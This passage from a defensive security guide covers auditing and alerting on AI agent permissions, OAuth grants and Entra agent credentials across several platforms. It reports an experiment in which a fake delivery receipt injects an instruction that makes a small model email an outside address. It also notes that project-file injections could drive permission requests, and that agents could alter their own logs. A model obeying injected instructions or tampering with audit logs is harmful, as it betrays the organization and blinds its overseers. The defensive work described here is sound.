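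OAuth wasn't built for long chains of delegation. Ibrahim and Li point out that a token's contents stay fixed after issue, and that passing authority down a chain would take several nested tokens. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey designs that address this, including tokens that cryptographically prevent the next agent from adding permissions. They also note that a sub-agent may keep working after the agent above it has changed its plan, which is a good reason to put an expiry time on every handover.

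*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding-agent design in which the host program sets a ceiling on authority for the whole task before the agent reads any files or tool output. Sub-agents can't receive authority beyond that ceiling. The delegating agent still proposes how much each sub-agent gets, so the ceiling limits what a bad proposal can grant but doesn't prevent one.

Even a scope that matches an agent's job may be too broad. Token Security's chief executive describes a hypothetical support pipeline in which one agent reads a message from someone who claims to be locked out of an account, then passes the account number to a second agent that can reset passwords. The second agent's scope fits its job, but no agent checks whether the sender has any right to that account. To prevent this, the first agent would have to pass on permission to reset only that one account, after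 a system other than the agents had verified the sender.

For the baseline, this means listing the sub-agents an agent may call, the most that each may receive, and for how long.

### A fixed list or permissions on demand

A fixed list suits an agent like the support agent, which does much the same work every week, so any new permission is unusual and worth checking. But the list has to cover every task the agent might get, so it includes more permissions than any single task needs. A fixed list also works poorly when nobody can predict what an agent will need. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent may discover that it needs a resource only after seeing its first results.

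The alternative is to start small and add permissions as the work requires them. Staykov says the risk then comes as "a hundred reasonable yeses", and illustrates it with an invented agent called Aria, which starts with two delegated permissions. Over about three months, its users approve access to SharePoint, ServiceNow and a finance system. Each approval is legitimate and has a reason behind it, so an auditor wouldn't find a bad decision, but by the end Aria has more excess access than any other identity in the organization.

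Staykov recommends reviewing whether an agent has used each scope recently and whether that use fits the original reason for granting it. Scopes that fail both tests would expire automatically. He also wants a technical owner and a business sponsor to answer for each agent, and says an agent without a current sponsor shouldn't hold sensitive delegated permissions.

Staykov's argument about how access accumulates seems right, but his remedy needs some changes. If a scope must fail both tests before it expires, one that an attacker uses every day won't expire, because it passes the first test. Failing the second test alone should be enough to trigger an investigation. Staykov also calls quarterly reviews unworkable for agents, which is fair, but an owner can review access every week and still look back over a year.

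The scenario also assumes that users can approve an agent's permissions as it works, but according to Microsoft's current documentation, they can't do this for agent identities. Leaving approval to administrators should mean fewer approvals, but a single approval on a blueprint can apply to many agents.

### What the Five Eyes agencies ask for

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts, whose permissions the organization checked only when it deployed the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and approves payments without triggering an alert.

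The guidance asks organizations to:

- keep a trusted registry of agents, tie each identity to approved roles, compare the registry periodically with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't in it;
- log changes in identity and privilege, and audit them regularly for drift;
- limit access to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed, and revoke elevated rights as soon as a sub-task ends;
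- issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done;
- stop agents from changing their own privileges, and from delegating without approval unless the delegation has an expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants.

An access baseline could serve as that registry. The guidance gives no timing more specific than "periodically" and "regularly," so each organization has to set its own review interval. The agencies also say organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably exclude an agent that can erase customer records.

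### What tighter permissions cost

Two experiments from autumn 2026 tested ways of giving agents less access. One of them, *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), looked at when permissions end. It used 12 simulated workflows of four to seven steps and counted, at each step, the permissions that an agent still held but no longer needed. Granting a fixed list of permissions for the whole task left an average of 13 of these "capability-steps" per workflow. Adding permissions on demand avoided granting them too early but also left 13, because they were never removed. A "step lease", which expires at the end of each step, left none.

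A small language model, Qwen2 7B, then ran a simulated mail task that involved reading, drafting, sending and archiving. In the attack runs, a fake delivery receipt arrived after the agent had sent the approved message. The receipt contained an instruction to send another message to an outside address. The agent sent this second message in all nine attack runs where permission to send persisted, and in none of the three with a step lease. It completed the required steps in all 24 runs, including those without an attack.

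The lease appeared to improve security without drawbacks in a test where the researchers had written down in advance exactly which permission each step needed. For this reason, they call the lease an upper bound. None of the workflows branched or needed the same permission twice, and the study excluded stolen credentials.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that uses a small language model to predict which permissions a task needs. The data were 600 synthetic task descriptions from six departments of a fictional company, each labeled with the permissions the task needed out of a possible 15. Noyan trained the model on 500 of the descriptions and tested it on the other 100. The system granted a permission only if the department was allowed to have it and the model predicted that the task needed it.

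Department limits alone removed 27.9% of the access, weighted by risk, compared with giving every task all 15 permissions. Adding the model's predictions raised that to 84.4%. But 23 of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, and the 84.4% reduction includes those mistaken removals. No agent carried out the tasks, but an agent missing a permission it needed would have had to ask for more access or fail.

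Before the experiment, Noyan required that fewer than 10% of tasks lose a needed permission and also set a minimum precision. No setting met both requirements. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model Noyan also tried, left only 11% of tasks without a needed permission when used on its own, but it gave 42% of tasks a permission they didn't need, compared with 23% for the small model at comparable settings. Noyan found that rare permissions in the data caused the most prediction errors. When a trial used a fixed list of allowed cases for one of these permissions, sending email outside the company, the share of tasks the small model left without a needed permission fell from 21% to 18%.

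## Collecting the events that show a change

The October comparison showed the owner that the support agent had gained Files.Read.All since June, but not when or how it got the permission, or who granted it. Logs can show these details if someone collected the right entries and kept them long enough.

### The minimum record for a credential event

Each platform logs credential events in its own format, so it helps to copy them into one common record. This invented example records the calendar permission the company approved on 14 August.

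| Field | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When did it happen, and when did the entry arrive? | 14 August 2026, 09:20 UTC; arrived 09:24 |
| Actor | Who or what made the change? | An identity administrator |
| Agent | Which agent gains, loses or uses access? | The European support agent, and any other that inherits from its blueprint |
| User represented | On whose behalf does the agent act? | The support manager |
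| Application | Which registered application received the access? | The support agents' blueprint |
| Grant or token identifier | Which later entries concern the same grant or token? | The grant's ID |
| Old and new scopes | What changed? | Mail.Read, Mail.Send and offline_access before; the same plus Calendars.Read after |
| Credential type | What kind of credential did someone create or use? | The administrator's login; no new credential |
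| Network address | Where did the request come from? | The company's office |
| Result | Did it succeed? | Yes |
| Approval reference | Had the company agreed to it? | The number of the change request |

The approval reference has to come from the company's own change-request system, because a platform's log shows only that an administrator made a change. In the record for Files.Read.All, that row would be blank.

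The result field is there because failed attempts, like the OAuth token grants that attackers tried at METR in May, can be an early sign of trouble. Google's *OAuth Token Audit Activity Events* has a separate deny event for refusals, which includes a reason, such as an administrator's block on the application.

#### Identifying a token without storing it

Logs should record a hash of each token rather than the token itself, because anyone who stole a log of working tokens could use them. A hash is a fixed-length string computed from the token. The same token always gives the same hash, so an analyst can count its uses, but nobody can feasibly recover a long random token from its hash. An attacker could recover a short or guessable key by hashing guesses until one matched, so the logging system should mix its own secret into the hash computation and store that secret separately from the logs.

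For companies that run GitHub on their own servers, GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists the fields hashed_token, token_id and token_scopes. A company that finds one of its tokens on a public website could hash the token the same way and search the log for events that used it.

A hash identifies only one token, and with rotation every exchange produces a new refresh token, so the record also needs the grant's ID to connect the exchanges.

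Tokens can also get into logs by accident. A tool that records complete request headers will record bearer tokens. Google's sample requests for reading its token log put the access token in the web address, which servers and proxies commonly log.

The program that collects the logs needs a credential too. For Slack, a workplace chat service, this is an organization owner's token with the auditlogs:read scope. The company should add this credential to a baseline like any other.

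### Event names on six platforms

The table draws on vendors' documentation, including Microsoft's list of audit activities, Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions* and *Event Types* from Okta, an identity management company. "None listed" means the vendor's list has no such event. "Not confirmed" means the event's name needs to be checked in the vendor's current catalog before anyone builds an alert on it.

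| Platform | New grant | Wider scope | New credential | Refresh | Revocation | Delay, history and paid tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra | Consent to application; Add delegated permission grant; Add app role assignment to service principal | No separate event; compare old and new values | Add service principal credentials; Update application - Certificates and secrets management | A sign-in entry, not an audit event | Remove delegated permission grant; Remove app role assignment from service principal; Remove service principal credentials | 7 to 30 days of history, depending on license |
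| Google Workspace | authorize | No separate event; compare scopes | None listed in the token log | None listed | revoke | Delay of a couple of hours; 6 months of history; API calls only in some editions |
| Okta | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | app.oauth2.token.grant.access_token records token creation; a separate refresh event is not confirmed | "Revoke API token", for API tokens; not confirmed for grants | Some events only in Okta Identity Engine |
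| Slack | app_installed | app_scopes_expanded | external_auth_oauth2_token_fetched, for outside services only | external_auth_oauth2_token_refreshed, for outside services only | app_uninstalled; external_auth_oauth2_token_deleted, for outside services only | Enterprise plan only |
| GitHub | Not confirmed | integration_installation.version_updated, in an older edition of the documentation | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
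| Salesforce | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

Salesforce's logs contained enough for Cloudflare's staff to reconstruct logins, queries and an export. Slack's log includes events with Salesforce in their names, such as salesforce_access_granted, but these record Slack's connection to Salesforce and can't replace Salesforce's own log.

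In Entra, an analyst has to look inside the log entry to see which permission an application received, because the event name doesn't show it. A community query, KQL Search's *Audit Logs Azure AD Role Management Permission Grant*, reads delegated scopes from the DelegatedPermissionGrant.Scope property and application permissions from AppRole.Value.

Microsoft's list also includes "Update StsRefreshTokenValidFrom Timestamp", without an explanation. The name suggests that it changes the date after which a user's refresh tokens must have been issued to work, so it probably belongs with the revocations.

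Google lists no refresh event, but an analyst can infer some refreshes from an application's activity. If access tokens last an hour and an application makes an API call at 3 p.m., it must have obtained a token since 2 p.m. The call doesn't show how many tokens the application obtained or whether someone else used a copy of the refresh token. According to Google's *OAuth log events*, a company can see API calls only if it has one of five editions, such as Enterprise Standard or Enterprise Plus.

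Okta has no ready-made report of the tokens issued to an application, but an administrator can count them with a query. Okta doesn't log calls to some of its OAuth endpoints, including "introspect", which checks whether a token is valid, and "userinfo", which returns details about the user. A thief could use either to test a stolen token without leaving an entry in Okta's system log. Okta's *Meaning of the "Revoke API token" Events Registered in System Logs* explains that the same event appears when Okta Mobile's tokens are automatically revoked and when a user logs out of that app. An administrator can tell them apart by the actor, which is system@okta.com for automatic revocations.

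#### Why an alert can miss an event it names

An alert that looks for an event's exact name can miss the event if the wording differs slightly. Microsoft's main list has "Add app role assignment to service principal", but its documentation for its Chinese cloud has "to the service principal". In the name of the event for a new secret on an application, Microsoft puts a hyphen after "Update application", while *Entra Agent ID* (2026), a guide from the monitoring company Datadog, uses a longer dash.

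The lists can also be out of date or incomplete. Microsoft warns that its list might not match what Entra currently logs, and Slack's *Using the Audit Logs API* says that its own is incomplete. It is safer to test each platform with a harmless application than to rely on its list. Installing the application, adding a scope, creating a secret, refreshing a token and revoking everything will show which log entries arrive and how long they take.

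### Finding an agent in Entra's logs

Entra logs agent events under names it already used for other accounts. It logs a new blueprint as "Add application", a new agent identity as "Add service principal", and a new user account for an agent as "Add user". Microsoft added an agentType field to distinguish agents from the rest.

| agentType | What it marks |
|---|---|
| notAgentic | A person, an ordinary application or another service identity |
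| agenticApp | A blueprint |
| agentIdentityBlueprintPrincipal | The account that represents a blueprint in an organization's directory |
| agenticAppInstance | An agent identity |
| agentIDuser | An agent's own user account |

A second field, blueprintId, identifies the blueprint an agent came from. The owner could use both fields to trace Files.Read.All:

1. Find the entries for new delegated grants and app role assignments between 1 June and 1 October, and look for Files.Read.All among the new values. This requires a saved copy of the log, because Entra itself doesn't go back four months.
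2. Check agentType for the account that received the permission. If it is agenticAppInstance, somebody gave the permission to a single agent. If it is agentIdentityBlueprintPrincipal, the permission went to the blueprint and other agents may have inherited it.
3. Use blueprintId to find the other agent identities made from that blueprint, such as the Asian support agent.
4. Check agentType for the account that made the change. If it is notAgentic, a person or ordinary software did it. Any other value means that an agent was involved in changing permissions, which the Five Eyes guidance tells organizations to prevent when the permissions are the agent's own.

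Microsoft's interface returns the values agentIdentityBlueprintPrincipal and agentIDuser only if the collecting program's request includes the header "Prefer: include-unknown-enum-members". Without that header, the owner might be unable to recognize a permission given to a blueprint in step 2.

Agents' sign-ins can appear in any of Entra's four sign-in logs, depending on how the agent authenticates. Microsoft labels agent accounts inconsistently. In the audit log, agentIDuser marks an agent's user account, but Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* gives "agent ID user" as the label for agent identities and "agent user" as the label for their user accounts. A filter based on the wrong page could select the wrong kind of account, so it is worth testing the filter by signing in with one of each.

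### How Slack logs a wider scope

Slack has a dedicated event for scope expansion. Suppose the support agent has a Slack app with the im:write scope, which lets it start direct messages. The app's developer now wants it to manage public channels, which requires channels:manage.

1. The developer adds the scope to the app's manifest, a file that describes the app. Slack logs app_manifest_updated. The app can't do anything new yet.
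2. If the company reviews apps, an administrator may have to approve the change, which Slack would log as app_approved.
3. Someone reinstalls the app, as most apps require, and accepts the new scope. Slack logs app_scopes_expanded, and the app can now manage channels.

The actor in the last entry is the person who reinstalled the app, not the developer who requested the scope. The entry should also identify the app and list its scopes. Slack includes previous values only in some events, so the collecting program should keep its own list of each app's scopes and compare new entries against it.

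An app can also reach more data without a new scope. Slack logs app_resources_added when an app receives access to a particular channel or to all public channels, and org_app_workspace_added when someone adds it to another workspace. An alert for app_scopes_expanded alone would miss both. Slack logs app_token_preserved when it keeps a token it would normally have revoked, usually because the app's owner or installer has left the organization. Somebody should then check whether the organization still wants the app.

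### When the log shows only the user

If a customer record changes and the database log lists the support manager as the user, she may have edited the record herself, or the agent may have edited it for her.

CrowdStrike's *The Identity Problem Hiding in AI Agent Deployments* traces this ambiguity to the access token, which can contain claims about the people and software involved. If the authorization server issues the token for the user, the user is the token's "subject" and the client_id field identifies the agent's software. Many services log the subject but not the client. Even a service that logs both can't tell two runs of the same agent apart, because they share a client_id. If the server issues the token to the agent itself, the usual access token format has no field for the user the agent might be acting for.

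An actor claim can separate the two. The token might then contain:

- **sub:** the support manager
- **act:** the European support agent

The subject claim identifies the person whose authority the agent uses, and the actor claim identifies the agent. Otsuka and colleagues describe tokens with both claims as a way to trace authority back to a person or organization. These tokens help only if each service copies both claims into its log. If the customer database copies only the subject, its log entry shows the manager but not the agent.

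Token claims that identify the user and the agent can't describe the relationship between them. CrowdStrike gives the example of an agent that handles personnel cases and has general access to salaries. It should look up an employee's salary only while working on that employee's case, but OAuth has no standard field for that condition. An actor claim also doesn't prove that the agent sent the request, because a thief who copies the token copies its claims too, and the agent will still appear in the log.

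Some platforms mark agents in the log instead. GitHub has an actor_is_agent field. Slack always records a user as the actor, though that user can be a bot account. It adds details of the app when a request comes through an app, and adds an acting_agent field when Slack's own assistant acts for someone.

Google has a true-or-false field called "By an agent" and another for the agent's ID, name and product. Product information currently covers only Google Workspace Studio, Google's own tool, with more agents to follow, so "False" might not rule out an agent from another vendor. A third field, "User approved", is either True or blank, so a blank doesn't mean the user refused.

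Until services consistently record who or what made each change, a company can give each agent its own application registration and have the agent's host log an ID for every run. An analyst can then match the 3 p.m. edit to a run by time and token. A match is good evidence, but not proof, because the manager could have been editing records at the same time.

### Changes that leave no entry

A customer may not see changes to credentials that its supplier manages. For example, a customer might create an agent from a blueprint that the supplier publishes in its own tenant (its separate area of Entra). The blueprint's credentials stay in the supplier's tenant, where, according to Datadog, the customer can't see them. If an attacker adds a secret to the blueprint, the change appears in the supplier's log, but the attacker can use that secret to take over the customer's agent.

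The customer can detect the secret once somebody signs in with it. Datadog suggests searching the service principal sign-in log for entries where `clientCredentialType` is `clientSecret` and `agentType` is `agentIdentityBlueprintPrincipal`. If the supplier has always used a certificate, the first sign-in with a secret is a reason to call them. Datadog also recommends building the blueprint in the customer's own tenant where possible, so that the customer controls its credentials and can see changes to them in its own log.

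The search finds nothing if nobody has used the secret, for instance because an attacker is saving it for later. The entry for its creation may then be the only trace in the logs of the company's own tenant. If the logs are kept for 30 days, an attacker could add a secret, wait 31 days and start using it after that entry has gone. The secret would still be among the blueprint's current credentials, so regularly comparing them with the baseline could find it.

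Keys used outside OAuth, like the one stolen from METR, leave even less to collect. Defenders can check the logs of whatever system creates such keys and the usage records of the service that accepts them. Slack logs app_variable_added when someone adds or changes a setting in an app's environment, which is a weak sign of a new or changed key because keys are often stored there.

### Late, missing and altered logs

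Google's *Data retention and lag times* lists a delay of a couple of hours for token events, compared with a couple of minutes for logins. It also states that some events may arrive later and that, in rare cases, Google might not report them at all. The bulk export at Cloudflare took just over three minutes, so an alert delayed by a couple of hours would have arrived after the export had finished.

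Delays can also make an alert miss an event permanently. If a program runs every 15 minutes and checks only events from the previous 15, it will never detect a new grant that reaches the log two hours late. The program should select entries by arrival time, or check a longer period each time and discard duplicates. This is why the record needs both the time an event happened and the time it reached the log.

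Setting up collection during an incident may be too late. Microsoft says logs can take up to three days to first appear in its analysis service, and about 24 hours in other security tools.

Google keeps token events for six months, which can also be too short. The log entry for the Vercel employee's approval could have expired before Context.ai found the intruder, although the grant itself would still have been in the list of connected applications.

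Entra has tighter limits, showing customers with a premium license only the past 30 days of logs. A customer that took six or seven weeks to notice an intruder, as Microsoft did with Midnight Blizzard, might find that the entries for new applications and their grants were already gone. Exporting the logs continuously solves this, and storing credential events should be cheap because there are few of them compared with sign-ins and API calls.

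The exported copy of the logs may be easier to change than the original. Google doesn't let administrators delete log data, and Slack's audit interface is read-only. But an agent that can write to the company's log storage could alter the copy, whether an attacker is controlling it or it is just tidying up files. An agent with administrator permissions might also be able to turn off the export. Logs that the agent writes about itself on its own server are the easiest to change.

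The company should therefore keep the copy in an account that neither the agent nor its deployment tools can change. It should also set an alert for when entries stop arriving. If Entra normally sends hundreds of entries an hour and then sends none, someone should investigate.

### A theft spread over three platforms

In this invented example, the support company has another agent under the same blueprint. It merges duplicate customer records at 2 a.m. each night, using application permissions. The company deploys its agents from GitHub through a service identity that is allowed to replace the blueprint's credentials.

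| Time on 9 September (UTC) | Log | Entry | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:05 | GitHub | A code-review integration receives more permissions, including write access to the deployment repository | The vendor released an update |
| 13:40 | Entra audit log | The deployment identity adds a secret to the blueprint | A routine replacement |
| 14:10 | Entra sign-in log | The blueprint signs in with a secret from an unfamiliar address | The company moved a server |
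| 14:12 | Customer database | The merging agent reads every customer record | It does this every night |

Together, the entries suggest that someone used the integration to change the deployment code, had that code create a secret, and used the secret to copy the customer records. GitHub's log doesn't include the secret or the records. Entra's log doesn't show how anyone gained control of the deployment identity or what they took. The database received a valid token with the right permissions, but its log doesn't show that the token came from a new secret.

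An alert on network addresses might catch the 14:10 sign-in, and a check against the baseline would catch the secret, because the baseline allows the blueprint a certificate but no secret. The company would learn from either that something was wrong, but it would still have to trace the secret back to the integration to stop the attacker from returning.

The analyst can connect the middle two entries through the blueprint's ID, and the last two through the merging agent's token request and the time. But the link between the GitHub repository and the deployment identity may not appear in either platform's log. The company has to record that link in advance, along with the IDs each platform uses for the same agent. Without that record, the analyst would see a software update on GitHub and a new secret in Entra 35 minutes apart, but would have no reason to connect them.

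## Deciding which permission changes deserve an alert

Most permission changes are harmless, and a company that collects them all will have more than it can investigate. For each change, the alerting system can interrupt someone immediately, open a ticket for someone to check by the next working day, or only log the change in case someone needs it for a later investigation.

### What each change lets an attacker do

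The last column of this table is a starting point for changes that nobody approved in advance.

| Change | What an attacker gains | Common innocent cause | Response if unapproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope added to an existing grant | More data or actions through an agent they already control | A new feature | Ticket; interrupt if the scope covers the whole organization or can change permissions |
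| New grant | A separate way in, which may outlast the first | An employee tries a new product | Ticket; log if company policy lets staff approve those scopes |
| Move from user to administrator consent | An agent that can act for any user who logs in, without asking that user | An administrator wants to spare colleagues the consent screen | Interrupt |
| New service identity | An account with no history to compare its behavior against | A team deploys an agent | Ticket |
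| New secret or certificate on an old identity | Everything that identity can already do, from any machine | Routine replacement | Interrupt |
| New role | Administrative powers, such as managing mailboxes | Someone fixes a permission error in a hurry | Interrupt for a privileged role; otherwise ticket |
| New owner | The ability to add credentials later | The previous owner changes jobs | Ticket; interrupt for a blueprint |
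| Changed redirect address | The authorization codes of users who log in | A developer tests on their own machine | Interrupt if the address is outside the company's domains; otherwise ticket |

These responses mostly follow the risk levels in Microsoft's security operations guide for applications. Microsoft rates new credentials as high risk, along with powerful delegated permissions that an administrator grants on behalf of all users. It rates a user's own consent as low risk, but advises checking it for high-risk permissions. That advice matters more than the rating, because the scopes indicate the danger better than who approved them. The "Allow All" grant at Vercel, for example, was a user's own consent.

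New credentials are hard to judge because routine replacement also produces them, and Microsoft advises replacing credentials frequently. A genuine replacement usually follows a schedule and uses the approved type of credential, and the old credential disappears soon afterwards. If the old one stays, someone may have added a second way in. Investigators should also check Microsoft's API, because the Entra administration website doesn't show every credential. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) describes rare cases in which a credential on a company's local copy of an outside application is visible through the API but not on the website.

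Extra scopes often have an ordinary explanation too. *Privilege Escalation via Scope Creep*, from the security nonprofit OWASP, lists changes made for testing that reach production without approval as one cause.

A redirect address is where the authorization server sends the user's browser after login, along with the authorization code. If an attacker adds their own address to a trusted application, they can collect codes from users who think they are logging in normally. For a confidential client, they would also need its secret to exchange a code for tokens. Elastic's *Entra ID OAuth Application Redirect URI Modified* points out that adding an address creates no new application or consent event, and that the application keeps its existing consents. An alert for new grants would therefore miss it. Elastic rates the change medium risk and Microsoft rates it high. The destination should determine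 the rating, since an address on the developer's own machine is much less worrying than a domain registered last week.

Microsoft rates a new owner as medium risk, which seems too low for an agent blueprint. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports about 460 tests of who can change agent objects in Entra. Blueprint owners could perform every tested action on the blueprint, including adding a secret, and so could holders of the Agent ID Administrator and AI Administrator roles. Sponsors could only add other sponsors, so a new sponsor needs logging but not an alert. The older Application Administrator role had no control over agent objects, so a company can't simply reuse its list of people who can take over ordinary applications.

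An account that gains a new owner and then a new credential deserves particular attention. ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026) describes a flaw that let Agent ID Administrators make themselves owners of accounts unrelated to agents, then add a password or certificate and act as those accounts. The security company Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft had fixed it everywhere by 9 April. Even with the fix, an attacker who takes over a legitimate owner's account can still add a credential.

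Microsoft stops agents from receiving some powerful permissions, but a company can't rely on this to prevent dangerous changes. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent identity, and Microsoft blocked 97 of them. For example, it blocked Application.ReadWrite.All but allowed Application.ReadUpdate.All, which also lets an agent add credentials to applications. An alert that covers only the best-known dangerous permissions would miss Application.ReadUpdate.All.

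### Why one new secret can expose every agent

An ordinary Entra application has one account in each tenant. According to Datadog's 2026 analysis of agent identities, a blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities per tenant, each of which can have its own user account. All of them depend on the blueprint's credential.

Someone who adds a secret to the blueprint can go through the token exchange as one agent, then repeat it with another agent's ID.

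At the support company, an attacker who added a secret to use the merging agent could also act as any other agent with application permissions under that blueprint. The European support agent is slightly better protected because it uses delegated permissions. To read the support manager's mail through it, the attacker would need a token from her login as well as the secret.

Compass Security found that the blueprint's token always included permission to create agent identities, even when neither the Entra website nor Microsoft's interface listed that permission. An attacker with the token could therefore also create a new agent, which could inherit whatever permissions the blueprint passed on. Disabling the one agent the attacker had used would not shut them out. An unexpected new agent identity is much more serious if someone has just added a secret to its blueprint.

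Inherited permissions don't appear on the agents themselves, so a reviewer who looks only at the agents can easily underestimate how much access such a secret gives. To rate the change, the reviewer has to check which permissions the blueprint holds and which of them its agents can inherit.

The affected agents may also be in another tenant. Datadog demonstrated this with a fictional company whose corporate tenant contained a blueprint with no agents. A subsidiary had used the same blueprint to create an agent that could issue temporary login passes to staff. After taking over an Agent ID Administrator in the corporate tenant, the attacker added a secret to the blueprint, used it to act as the subsidiary's agent, and became Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Entra, in the subsidiary's tenant. An alert based on the number of agents in the corporate tenant would have rated the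 new secret as harmless.

For this reason, any unapproved credential on a blueprint should trigger an alert that interrupts someone, even if the blueprint has no visible agents. In another demonstration, by Compass Security, a blueprint owner added a secret and used one of the blueprint's agents to become Global Administrator. The timestamps in the published output are less than eight minutes apart. A real attacker might take longer, since the tester knew exactly what to do, but a ticket for the next working day would still be too slow.

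Microsoft has announced its own detections for risky agent behavior. When Datadog checked in July 2026, Microsoft's documentation described all of them as offline.

### A rule for choosing the response

The type of change gives a default, but the same change can be routine on Tuesday and alarming on Sunday night. Four questions help to separate the two:

1. **How much power does it add?** A change is powerful if it gives access to data across the organization, lets someone act as another identity, or lets them change permissions or credentials. Permission to read one mailbox can also qualify, if other systems send login links to that mailbox.
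2. **Does it match the access baseline?** The approval should cover this agent, this permission and roughly this time.
3. **Who made it?** The person or system should be one that normally makes this kind of change.
4. **What happened just before?** Over the previous week, for example, the identity may have gained a new owner, or the person making the change may have logged in from an unfamiliar address.

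The answers lead to a response as follows.

| | Nothing wrong with the actor or earlier events | Something wrong with either |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Log | Ticket |
| Unapproved, not powerful | Ticket | Interrupt |
| Unapproved and powerful | Interrupt | Interrupt |

An approved change can still warrant a ticket because an attacker might control the approver's account. It can also be hard to tell who made a change. Okta's *Assess AI agents that have privileged OAuth scopes* describes a check that identifies the user who was logged in to the browser, but warns that somebody else may have granted the scopes. The check alone is therefore not enough to accuse or clear that user.

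On 14 August, an identity administrator working from the company's office added Calendars.Read to the support agents' blueprint. The system only logs this change, because the permission isn't powerful, the change matches its request, and nothing unusual happened beforehand. If the request had covered only the European agent, the Asian agent would have inherited access without approval, and that would need a ticket.

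In a hypothetical case, a salesperson connects a meeting-notes agent to her calendar and grants it Calendars.Read and offline_access. Nobody has approved the product, and company policy doesn't let staff approve it themselves. The agent can read only her calendar, and she is the person you would expect to connect it. The grant gets a ticket, and somebody asks her the next day whether she still wants the agent.

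In the theft spread over three platforms, the deployment identity added a secret to the blueprint at 13:40 on 9 September. That identity normally replaces the blueprint's credentials, so the answer to the third question is reassuring. But the secret gave access to every customer record, and the baseline allowed only a certificate. Those two facts justify an immediate alert, even if nobody knows about the GitHub change 35 minutes earlier. The attacker first used the secret at 14:10, so an immediate alert would have left half an hour to remove it.

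### Permission requests while a task runs

Some agents gain permissions as part of their normal work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. Its *Authorization* specification (28 July 2026) describes how an agent can ask for more access during a task. For example, a coding agent that has permission only to read a project's files would need more access if its user asked it to correct one of them.

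1. The agent tries to save the correction, using an access token that has only the files:read scope.
2. The server refuses, returning the error "insufficient_scope" and a list of the scopes the operation needs, in this case files:write.
3. The agent's client software adds files:write to the scopes it has requested before, and starts a new authorization for the whole set.
4. The user approves, and the authorization server issues a new token.
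5. The client retries the original request. If it still fails after a few attempts, the client should give up.

Long tasks may need extra privileges as new information arrives, as Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation. Requesting those privileges during the task is called step-up authorization in MCP. An alert for every scope expansion would go off whenever such an agent did something new.

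Step 3 can only add scopes. The July revision clarified that clients should keep the earlier scopes, so that an agent doesn't lose permission to read when it gains permission to write. But step-up authorization has no step for giving a scope back when the agent has finished with it. Since the client combines the scopes it has requested, whether or not the user granted them, a scope the user once refused could also reappear in a later request. Model Context Protocol's security guidance advises clients to remember recent refusals so they don't keep asking.

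An agent acting for a user should attempt step-up authorization, while one acting on its own behalf may either attempt it or stop. A company could configure its overnight merging agent to stop, so that any scope the agent gained would be unusual and the normal rule would apply. Accounts differ on who can approve extra scopes for an agent identity in Entra. Staykov, who works on these identities at Microsoft, describes users approving delegated permissions as the agent works. According to Microsoft's documentation, an administrator must approve them on the blueprint beforehand, so step-up authorization would have to wait for an administrator. A company can check which account is right by requesting an extra scope in a test tenant.

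For agents that use step-up authorization, the baseline needs a starting set of scopes and a ceiling that defines which scopes the agent may request during a task without a new change request. The system can log increases within the ceiling and treat anything beyond it as unapproved.

Each increase should also follow a refusal like the one in step 2. Under MCP's guidance, servers should log the requested and granted scopes with an identifier that connects the entries. A wider scope with no refusal before it may have come from outside the task. But a refusal doesn't prove that the request was legitimate, because a hidden instruction in a project file could lead the agent to attempt a change, receive the error and ask the user for permission. The log would contain the same sequence as in a legitimate task, and the user may approve the request without knowing what prompted it.

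Badly designed servers also create noise. The Model Context Protocol warns against listing every scope each time a server refuses a request, because the client may then ask for all of them to perform one small task.

*MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) is a user's bug report about version 2.4.21 of Cursor, a coding tool. The user got an error for a missing scope but had to log out and repeat the whole consent process to obtain the scope. With a client like that, an ordinary scope expansion might appear in the log as a new grant. The report is from February and later versions may behave differently, so it's worth testing each client before setting alerts for it.

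### Watching how fast an agent gains scopes

Even if a single new scope is normal, an unusual number of them might be a warning. Staykov proposes monitoring "scope-acquisition velocity", the pace at which an agent gains permissions. He expects a useful agent to gain scopes in bursts that follow human work. A sudden request for broad scopes outside that pattern would justify an urgent alert.

He doesn't test the idea on real data, but his example of Aria allows a rough check. If its "hundred reasonable yeses" are literally 100 approvals in a 13-week quarter, Aria gains about eight scopes a week. An attacker who adds three more one Sunday night brings that week's total to 11. If approvals arrived independently at an average of eight a week, about 18% of ordinary weeks would have 11 or more. Bursts would make high counts more common. A weekly alert set at 11 would catch this attacker but would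 also raise about nine false alarms a year.

In *Finding Out What Your AI Agents Actually Got*, Staykov suggests basing this kind of detection on a weekly snapshot of each agent's grants. A snapshot could reveal the attacker's scopes up to a week late, and would miss any scope that the attacker added and removed between snapshots. Individual log entries would be much better because they show when each approval happened. Three approvals within ten minutes on a Sunday night would stand out for an agent that normally gains scopes on weekday afternoons, even if the weekly total is unremarkable.

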